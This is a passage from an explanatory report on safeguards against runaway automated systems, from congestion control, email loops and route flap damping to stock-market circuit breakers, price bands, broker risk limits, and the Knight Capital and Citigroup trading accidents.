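Once most senders follow the rules, one that ignores them can take capacity from the rest. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), a guideline for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes Internet standards, describes a simulation of this problem. Three TCP transfers share a line with a fourth sender that never slows down. The fourth sender's packets must then cross a second line with only about 9% of the shared line's capacity.

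The TCP transfers get 98.5% of the shared line's capacity when the fourth sender uses less than 1%, but only 2.4% when it tries to send at 131.5%. At that rate, the fourth sender's receiver gets 8.4%. Routers discard the rest of its packets at the second line, after they have crossed the shared one, which wastes nearly 90% of the shared line's capacity. The fourth sender could have delivered just as much by sending at less than a tenth of that rate.

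Floyd is less worried about a few such senders than about many, since each accounts for little of the Internet's traffic. The greater danger is an arms race. A company could advertise a "faster TCP" that backs off less than its competitors' versions, and they might respond in kind until the Internet was permanently congested. Some web browsers had already gained speed by opening several connections to the same site, each with its own window. In response, a web standard recommended at most two connections per server.

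A recommendation can't force anyone to comply, but TCP usually comes with the operating system, so most users would have had to make a deliberate effort to break the rules. For other traffic, Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, argued that routers should identify large senders that don't slow down and restrict their bandwidth. Nagle had suggested something similar in 1984, after the faulty computer cut off Ford's network. Rules inside each sender ended the collapse, but preventing another one when some senders ignore those rules may require some enforcement by the network itself.

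### E-mail programs that answer each other

Automatic e-mail replies can form an even simpler loop. If Ana and Ben are both on holiday and Ana's program replies to a message from Ben, his program may reply to hers, and so on. Each reply causes one more, so the loop multiplier is exactly 1 and the exchange continues without growing. If a program sends several replies to each message it receives, the number of messages grows until something breaks.

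*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed Internet standard, sets out two safeguards. Programs should label automatic replies with an "Auto-Submitted" header, a line of information that accompanies the message, and should not reply automatically to messages with this label. An out-of-office program should also, by default, send the same person no more than one reply in seven days.

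The label works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. Tournoij (2015), a programmer who tested his own detector on about 100,000 e-mails, found that some systems use other labels or none. He therefore also recommends limiting how often a program replies to the same address. The limit works without the other program's cooperation because one missing reply ends the exchange, just as a price ceiling on either Amazon bot would have stopped their runaway pricing.

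### Route flap damping

Another Internet safeguard caused problems of its own. Networks announce which blocks of addresses they can reach, and routers use these announcements to choose routes. If a faulty line repeatedly fails and recovers, its route "flaps", and each change sends update messages across the Internet. In the early 1990s, this could overload routers until they repeatedly crashed and restarted, according to RIPE, a forum of network operators in Europe.

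Engineers responded in 1993 with route flap damping, a kind of circuit breaker for unstable routes. Each time a route changes, a router adds penalty points to it. Once the points pass a threshold, the router ignores the route until enough of them have expired. Manufacturers had chosen different settings, so *RIPE Routing-WG Recommendation for coordinated route-flap damping parameters* (Barber, Doran and colleagues, 1998) proposed common ones for all Internet providers.

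The routers counted update messages, but one brief failure can cause several. Suppose a company's site has many connections to the Internet and its own line fails for a few seconds. A distant router may try three alternative routes before it learns that none works. With Cisco's default settings, the router adds 500 points for each change of route and 1,000 for the final withdrawal. The total of 2,500 exceeds the threshold of 2,000. The points halve every 15 minutes, so the router ignores the working route for about 26 minutes, until the total falls below 750. A site with fewer connections might have stayed below the threshold.

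Bush, Griffin and Mao tested for this effect in *Route flap damping: harmful?* (2002) by switching test routes on and off at known times. Their slides show routers suppressing a route after a brief interruption. In 2006, *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl) reversed RIPE's earlier advice. Routers had become more powerful, so flapping was less of a threat, and RIPE now considered the cure "worse than the disease". Many operators switched damping off.

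Later measurements showed that the thresholds were the main problem. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, used a week of real traffic in which 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the update messages. They compared how different thresholds would have performed:

| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
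| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared 90% of the address blocks that routers would otherwise have suppressed, but lost more than half of the reduction in messages. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They suggest a test mode in which a router calculates which routes it would suppress without suppressing them. The higher thresholds should also make it slightly harder for an attacker to make routers ignore somebody else's route by faking flapping.

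To avoid disrupting existing networks, Pelsser and colleagues advised manufacturers to keep their default settings. An operator who switched damping on without adjusting it would therefore still get the old threshold. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (2020), Gray, Mosig and colleagues found that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, most with the outdated defaults.

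## Trading halts and price bands since 2010

Route flap damping cut off working routes because its threshold was too low. On 6 May 2010, US stock exchanges had the opposite problem, a circuit breaker with a threshold too high to stop the crash. A circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The exchanges' rule was to halt trading in all US shares if the Dow fell 10% below the previous day's close, but the Dow's loss peaked at about 9%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have triggered a halt, because the crash started minutes after 2:30 p.m., when the rule stopped applying to falls of that size.

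Since 2010, US regulators and exchanges have lowered the threshold for market-wide halts and added rules for individual shares. The market-wide halts worked roughly as planned in March 2020, but the rules for individual shares probably kept some prices wrong for longer in August 2015. China abandoned its own circuit breaker after four trading days.

### Halts for the whole market

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, recount the history in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points, about 12% and 19% of the Dow at the time. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage, and by 1997 even the raised thresholds of 350 and 550 points were only about 5%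 and 8%.

On 27 October 1997, a 350-point (4.54%) fall in the Dow stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. The market reopened at 3:06 p.m. and fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered the second threshold and closed it for the day. SEC staff saw little evidence that the market had run short of liquidity, and noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with declines of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to halt trading in the 2010 flash crash.

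Under the current rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, the S&P 500 is compared with its previous close once a second. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

### Price bands for individual shares

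A market-wide halt depends on the movement of an index, so it can't stop one company's shares from falling to a cent while the index recovers. The first new rule after the crash therefore applied to individual shares. From 10 June 2010, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in that share stopped for at least five minutes. The exchanges extended this rule to other large companies and some funds in September 2010, and to the remaining shares in June 2011.

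In the SEC staff paper *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) point out that only a completed trade could trigger these pauses. At least one bad trade therefore had to happen first, and a single erroneous trade could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally.

Between April 2013 and May 2014, a newer rule, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), replaced the pauses in stages, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. The rule sets a moving price band for each share, and trading venues will not execute trades outside it. Each band is centred on a reference price, which is the share's average trade price over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan's website, the reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, and at most once every 30 seconds.

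For large companies and heavily traded funds, the band extends 5% above and below the reference price. It extends 10% for most other shares and is wider for shares priced at $3 or less. The 5% bands double during the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

If a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, about where Accenture's shares stood before they collapsed in 2010, the price band runs from $38 to $42.

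1. A large sale uses up all offers to buy at $38 or more. The next offer to buy is at $35. In 2010, the sale would have continued at $35 and then at lower prices, but now the exchanges treat the $35 offer as unexecutable.
2. The seller offers the remaining shares at $38. Because the cheapest offer to sell is now at the edge of the band, the share enters a "limit state", in which it can trade at $38 but no lower.
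3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, or the seller withdraws them, normal trading continues.
4. Otherwise, the company's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies to every venue. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.
5. Trading resumes with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. If this price is $36, it becomes the new reference price, and the new band runs from $34.20 to $37.80.

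The 15-second wait prevents most pauses. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states in 2025, of which only 10,763 (about 11%) led to a pause. That is about 43 pauses a day among more than 10,000 shares and funds. About 65% of the pauses affected shares priced at $3 or more outside the large indices, although these shares make up only 41% of the securities. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to the old band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses followed a brief shortage of orders rather than news about the company.

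A price band, like any moving limit, can miss a steady fall. If trades are spread evenly over time, a five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind the current price, so a share that falls 1% a minute is about 2.5% below its average. The reference price can lag by another 1%, which puts the share at most about 3.5% below it. The share would never reach a 5% band, even while losing 26% of its value in half an hour.

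The first wave of the 2010 crash would probably have stayed within such a band too. If a share had fallen steadily from a stable price at the E-mini's pace, nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, its reference price, a five-minute average, would have dropped by about 1.75%, leaving the share 3–4% below it. The bands would have helped mainly in the second wave, among individual shares. The lower market-wide threshold would have been more useful in the first wave, because the market would probably have crossed it.

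### Placeholder quotes and cancelled trades

In December 2010, a ban on placeholder quotes took effect. Market makers must now keep their offers within a set distance of the best price in the market. For the largest companies, that distance was 8% during most of the day. The ban ended the one-cent offers to buy that market makers had posted to meet their obligation to quote. It doesn't guarantee much liquidity, however, because an offer for as few as 100 shares meets the requirement.

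The exchanges can also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. For the 2010 crash, they and FINRA set the 60% limit only after the market had closed, so traders could not have known it when they traded. If a share was at $40 before the crash, a customer who sold at $15.90 had the sale cancelled, but one who sold at $16.10 lost about $24 a share.

Cancellation can also hurt people who bought during the crash. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and resold them at $30. The exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale, leaving the trader owing 1,000 shares. Buying them at $40 would have turned an apparent profit of $15,000 into a loss of $10,000. A trader who fears this has less reason to buy in a crash, when buyers are scarce. In September 2010, the SEC approved fixed cancellation thresholds that traders could know in advance.

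Moise and Flaherty found no reduction in cancelled trades under price bands compared with the earlier single-stock pauses, even though bands should make cancellations rarer by preventing the worst trades. The number of cancelled trades fell in the first phase of the new rule, but it also fell for shares that didn't have bands yet. In the second phase, it was higher than before. Their data included trades cancelled for any reason, so a modest fall in clearly erroneous ones could have gone unnoticed.

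### New bands for overnight trading

The bands have so far applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but exchanges are preparing to trade for most of the night. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the SEC allowed Nasdaq on 10 April 2026 to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, partly so it could compete with round-the-clock markets for digital assets.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds temporary bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which should start on 6 December 2026. They are fixed for the night and based on two prices, the official close and the last sizeable trade before 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $50 and then drops to $46 on bad news, the lower limit is 20% below $46, or $36.80, and the upper limit is 20% above $50, or $60. (Cheap shares and funds that use leverage have wider bands.)

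Trading will not pause automatically when a share reaches an overnight limit. The share's main exchange can still halt trading, but the halt lasts until the overnight session ends, when more traders should be available to help set a price.

### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

Price bands had their first major test on Monday, 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off that followed worries about China's economy. The main account is the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary. The index fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. It was back above its opening price by 9:40 and ended the day down 4.2%.

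Out-of-date prices in the S&P 500 kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. The published index mostly used prices from each company's main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange, which still opened some shares partly by hand, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Until a share opened there, the index counted it at Friday's closing price, even if it was trading for much less elsewhere. The published S&P 500 never fell more than 5.2%, but a calculation from live prices put the fall in SPY's holdings at 8%, enough for a halt.

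The halts in individual securities caused more controversy. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, while 80% of such products had none. SEC chair Mary Jo White acknowledged that some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

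Arbitrage normally closes such a gap, but on 24 August it was risky because some of the shares hadn't opened and trading in the fund might halt before an arbitrageur could complete both sides of the trade.

Halts could also slow the recovery. Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $50 a share reopens at $35 with a 5% band. Its price can't rise above $36.75 without another limit state. If every pause ended with an auction at the edge of the old band, the fund would need seven more pauses, or at least 35 minutes, to return to $50. An auction could take the price straight back to $50, but exchanges set limits, called collars, on how far the auction price could move. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the halts slowed the funds' rebound, and the collars were one of the problems the SEC's staff examined. In *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data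 Dump* (2015), Nadig reports that about 60% of the halts happened while prices were rising from their lows.

The halts probably prolonged wrong prices that had other causes. In the opening minutes, before many funds paused, the quantity on offer near the best price was already more than 90% below normal for funds. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, found that the pauses resulted from a surge in volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Late openings in New York don't fully explain the disruption either, because QQQ, a fund that holds Nasdaq companies, was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

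### Repairs to the bands

In July 2016, the exchanges changed how they set the day's first reference price for a security with no opening trade. They had been using the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If a rarely traded fund was worth $47, but the only offers at 9:30 a.m. were to buy at $10 and to sell at $48, the reference price was $29. A 10% band then ran from $26.10 to $31.90, so nobody could trade the fund near $47. Since the change, the exchanges have used the previous day's closing price.

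The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that after this change, securities without an opening trade became less likely to be paused but more likely to spend at least five minutes in a "straddle state", in which the best offer on one side of the market is outside the band, so nobody can accept it. Exchanges may pause trading to resolve a straddle state, but they had never done so at the time of the analysis.

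Reopening after a halt was another weak point. ICI, a fund industry association, noted that some halts in 2015 began within a minute of trading starting or resuming, and that exchanges had no common rule for reopening. The exchanges have since revised their procedures so that when an auction can't match buyers and sellers within the allowed price range, the main exchange extends the auction and widens the range. The price can then move further while more orders arrive.

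### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold first triggered a trading halt on 9 March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19 and a collapse in oil prices. It triggered three more halts within nine days. The table uses the MWCB Working Group's figures, with losses measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 that day | Close |
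|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On 16 March, the halt began one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. In each halt, more than 9,000 shares and funds promptly stopped trading on all US exchanges. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end.

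Futures halts were less well coordinated because CME didn't receive the automatic halt message. Its staff waited on a conference call with the New York Stock Exchange and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and related options over the four delays, and CME let these trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

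The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. As evidence, it showed that the second-by-second movement of quoted prices soon fell to the level of other turbulent days that spring. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts hadn't driven traders away.

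The exchanges were evaluating their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. A more serious problem is that the review had no similar days without halts for comparison, and volatility often falls after a sudden shock even without a halt. Since 1962, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times, including the four in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade group, studied the March halts and found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the halts.

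### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading in shares stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day.

The index crossed both thresholds on the first day. After the 15-minute halt ended, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in six or seven minutes. On 7 January, the first halt came about 15 minutes after the opening, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

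Investors had other reasons to sell that week, since the yuan was weakening and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But no news of comparable importance arrived in those few minutes after the halts. The most likely explanation is that many people sold because they expected the market to close. On 11 January, without the circuit breaker, the CSI 300 again fell by about 5% but didn't continue to 7%. This fits the same explanation, though a single day is only weak evidence.

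### How a threshold can attract the price

The simplest version of this "magnet effect" resembles a bank run. Somebody who needs to sell today and thinks the market may close in ten minutes should sell now. If many people think this way, the safeguard itself adds to the selling that pushes the price to the threshold, creating a feedback loop.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows mathematically that a magnet effect can occur even if nobody panics. In its model, investors who are optimistic about a share borrow money from pessimists to buy more of it. While the market is open, the optimists can borrow safely because they can sell a little whenever the price falls. During a halt they can't sell, but news keeps arriving, and the price could be far lower when trading resumes. To avoid bankruptcy, they must repay their loans before the halt begins by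 selling shares to the pessimists, who will buy them only at a lower price.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. The optimists have most of the money, so the price is $97. Trading will halt if the price falls to $93. Now bad news lowers everyone's estimate by 3%. Without a halt rule, the price would fall to about $94. But with the threshold so close, the optimists start to repay their loans, and the price moves towards the pessimists' new estimate of $87.30. It reaches $93 on the way and triggers the halt, which the news alone would not have done.

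The model predicts that a circuit breaker lowers prices, increases volatility and makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The last effect becomes stronger as the price gets closer to the threshold. Surprisingly, volatility increases most when pessimists own only a small part of the total wealth. Their opinion normally hardly affects the price, so the change is large when it suddenly determines the price.

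The model covers the drawbacks of a halt but leaves out its main possible benefits. It contains no faulty programs, no market makers who withdraw because they distrust the data, and nobody who needs time to find out what is happening. It therefore can't show whether a circuit breaker is worthwhile overall.

In 2016, a group that advised the SEC cited China's experience and proposed raising the 7% threshold back to 10%. After March 2020, the MWCB Working Group disagreed, saying it had found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March before rising again, and on 16 March it came within one percentage point of the 13% threshold. The Working Group also argued that 7% had no special pull because the index fell further after each 7% halt. This argument is weak because the 7% halt can happen only once a day, so the threshold no longer matters after trading resumes.

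Three of the four halts also began within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight selling of futures, so a magnet effect had very little time to develop. It would have been easiest to see on 18 March, when the index fell for about two hours before the halt. The review is therefore good evidence against a magnet effect as strong as the one in China, but it can't rule out a weaker one.

There is better evidence that very short pauses restore liquidity. The E-mini price recovered after trading paused for five seconds in 2010, and almost nine in ten limit states in 2025 ended within 15 seconds without a longer pause. This evidence also lacks a comparison with similar moments without a pause, but limit states are so common that a severe magnet effect at the edge of the bands should have caused many more pauses.

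### Threshold, length and reopening

The differences between these cases are easier to understand if we compare what investors expected after the first halt.

| Event | First halt | Next threshold | What happens there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 350 points (4.54%) | 550 points (about 7%) | Market closes for the day | Crossed 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Market closes for the day | Crossed within minutes, twice |
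| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Another 15-minute halt | Not crossed on any of four days |

In the US in 1997 and in China, only two or three percentage points separated the first halt from the closure of the market. After October 1997, many US officials thought that the close thresholds and the prospect of an early close might have increased selling after the first halt. In March 2020, the next threshold was further away and would only have led to another short halt. These cases come from different markets and decades, so we can't tell from them which of these two changes mattered more, but both changes fit Chen and colleagues' theory.

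A shorter halt is less dangerous for investors who have borrowed money. If news arrives at a steady rate, typical price changes grow with the square root of time, so over 15 minutes they are only about a fifth as large as over a full trading day of six and a half hours:

√(15 / 390) ≈ 0.2

But a halt also has to be long enough to be useful. Limit Up-Limit Down gives programs 15 seconds to react and then gives people five minutes. As their technology improved, the exchanges shortened market-wide halts in steps, from one or two hours in 1988 to 15 minutes.

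Whether a halt helps depends on the auction that reopens trading. After the halts of March 2020, funds on two exchanges that used gradually widening price collars were less likely to pause again than funds on Nasdaq, which didn't yet have such collars for these reopenings. The exchanges list different funds, so other factors may explain some of the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted similar collars. CME now reopens its share index futures five minutes before the shares, so that traders have a recent price to guide their orders.

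### What a halt needs

A halt needs a measurement that reliably indicates trouble. The MWCB Working Group considered replacing the S&P 500 with the E-mini or SPY, whose prices would have shown the fall in August 2015 more accurately. It rejected this because a single large order can briefly distort the price of one product and might halt the whole market by mistake. An index of 500 shares is harder to distort, but it is out of date when the prices it includes are. The group also recommended a second, independent calculation of the index in case the first one fails. Even with accurate data, a rule may not trigger when it should. In one simulation with language-model traders, described below, the US pause didn't start.

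A halt also requires somebody who can refuse trades. An exchange can do this without the traders' consent because every order has to pass through its computers. It doesn't need to know which program caused a crash, or whether any program is at fault, so halts are useful against failures that arise from how programs interact.

When an asset trades on several venues, they all have to stop together. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading on its own, and orders went elsewhere. Limit Up-Limit Down solves this for shares by applying the same price bands and pauses at all venues. Share and futures markets were less closely coordinated in March 2020, when CME still had to halt trading by hand. Cryptocurrency exchanges were even less coordinated in October 2025.

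Finally, enough participants have to return with new orders. This requires practice, because a program that has never received a halt message may fail to resume trading. The US exchanges' shared data systems run four tests a year, and the MWCB Working Group recommended requiring important trading firms to join at least one. These firms would have to confirm that they can process halt and restart messages and then send orders as normal. In March 2020, firms were at first unsure how the exchanges' procedures differed, such as when they could submit or cancel orders. S&P 500 shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, partly because firms had already been through three real ones.

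## Limits and tests inside each trading firm

A trading halt at an exchange stops every firm, including those whose programs work properly. A firm can act earlier by testing its programs before using them and by blocking unreasonable orders before they leave its computers. US rules now require such blocks, and European rules require tests as well. Better limits would have prevented most of the damage in the large accidents at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022. Limits and tests offer less protection against failures caused by interactions between different firms' programs, because each firm tests and limits only its own.

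### The Market Access Rule

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it applies to firms that can trade securities directly on an exchange or alternative trading venue, including those that give customers direct access. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule* adds that the rule also covers trading with a firm's own money and requires checks to run automatically before a trade.

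The firm's systems must block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- orders that break a regulation the firm has to satisfy before sending them, or that are for securities the customer or firm may not trade.

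The credit and capital limits apply to the combined value of orders. If a customer has a limit of $10 million and has already bought $9 million of shares, the broker's system must reject an order for another $2 million, even if the customer sends orders of that size every day.

The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", according to SEC staff guidance on the rule. A customer who wants to trade quickly has a reason to loosen the limits, while the broker and other traders may have to bear the losses. There is one exception, according to Mondaq. A broker can sign a written contract that hands over certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer.

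Keeping a hard limit on orders, positions or losses outside the trading algorithm also has a technical benefit. If the algorithm miscounts its own trades, a limit that relies on the same count will fail too. A separate check can add up the orders and trades itself, and it doesn't need information about why the algorithm is buying.

The rule wouldn't have stopped the large sale in the 2010 crash, because it covers securities and the fund company was selling futures. Even a similar rule for futures might have let the orders through, because the company intended the sale, could afford it and entered its orders in small quantities. Hard limits are best at catching unintended orders.

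### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of unintended orders. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

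In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

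The seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same orders activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling after each customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

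In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades for over 397 million shares. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 companies, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the share price moved by over 10%.

The accident moved prices throughout the market, but it came from a fault at one firm, not from the interaction between firms' programs. Power Peg would have kept trading even if every other firm's program had been replaced with a recording. Knight could have found the fault by testing the eighth server alone, and the SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

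### The limit that would have stopped Knight

SMARS's unwanted trades went into an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to the system that sent orders. If it had, the limit would have stopped the trading within seconds. Knight built up positions of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed the limit in about one second. Trading was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at an eighth of the average pace, the account would have reached the limit in under seven seconds.

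A limit that low might have caused false alarms, because the account also held positions from other sources. But even a limit of $100 million, fifty times as high, would have stopped the trading after about 41 seconds at the average pace. Knight's final loss was about 7% of its positions, which would be about $7 million on positions of $100 million.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check would have found the problem as soon as SMARS bought more shares than a customer had ordered, even without a dollar limit.

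Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw large positions appear in the account when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring program didn't show the account's limit or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and without them a kill switch is of little use.

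The Market Access Rule had been in force for over a year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, after listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. The department hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

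One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached their loss limits, so the necessary technology was available. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading firm had several hard limits that worked on 2 May 2022, but it lacked the one it needed most. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the more detailed chronology, in London time.

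A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. One unit cost more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but a missing data feed had made the system use a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total.

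At 8:56 a.m., the system displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. Of these 711, 65 were "hard blocks", which a trader can't override (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Final Notice*, 2024). The rest were "soft blocks", which the trader dismissed all at once without scrolling down. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, roughly 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

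The automatic safeguards stopped most of the basket:

| Safeguard | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each order | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 | about $25 billion |

Citigroup also benefited from the selling algorithm the trader had chosen, which spread the orders over the rest of the day. The trader noticed an unexpected and rapidly growing position at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the algorithm. Citigroup lost $48 million.

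The staff responsible for watching the orders didn't stop them. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering team called other desks and searched the news for an explanation while the market fell. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

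### Why limits on each order were not enough

Citigroup's main hard limit blocked any single order above $2 billion, but no hard limit applied to the basket as a whole. The basket's 349 orders totaled $444 billion, an average of about $1.27 billion each, so if the index had given every company the same weight, the limit would have blocked none of them.

Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of a basket since 2013, and by the time of the accident the limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup introduced one there eleven days after the accident and lowered the limit for a single order to $250 million. The lower order limit would still have allowed 349 orders totalling $87 billion, so it couldn't have replaced the limit on the basket.

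The same problem exists between firms. If each of 50 firms may sell up to $1 billion of shares, together they can sell $50 billion without breaking any firm's limit. In a feedback loop, each firm's limit caps how much it can sell, but with many firms in the market, the price could fall a long way before enough of them reached their limits. No firm can limit the total, because each sees only its own orders in full.

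Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, the firm raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and then didn't review it for over two years. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup lowered the threshold back to 5% four days later.

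The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each of its software systems separately but not the flow of an order from one system to the next. The joint evaluation gap that Reid and colleagues describe between organisations can therefore also arise inside a single firm, even though the firm has access to all its own systems.

The accident began with one person's typing error and inadequate limits at one firm. Other firms' programs may have made the effects worse. Within five minutes of the start of the sale, a broad index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's sales and does not estimate how much of it came from other traders' reactions.

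The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a group of barristers, one of whom advised the authority on the case.

### What European firms must test

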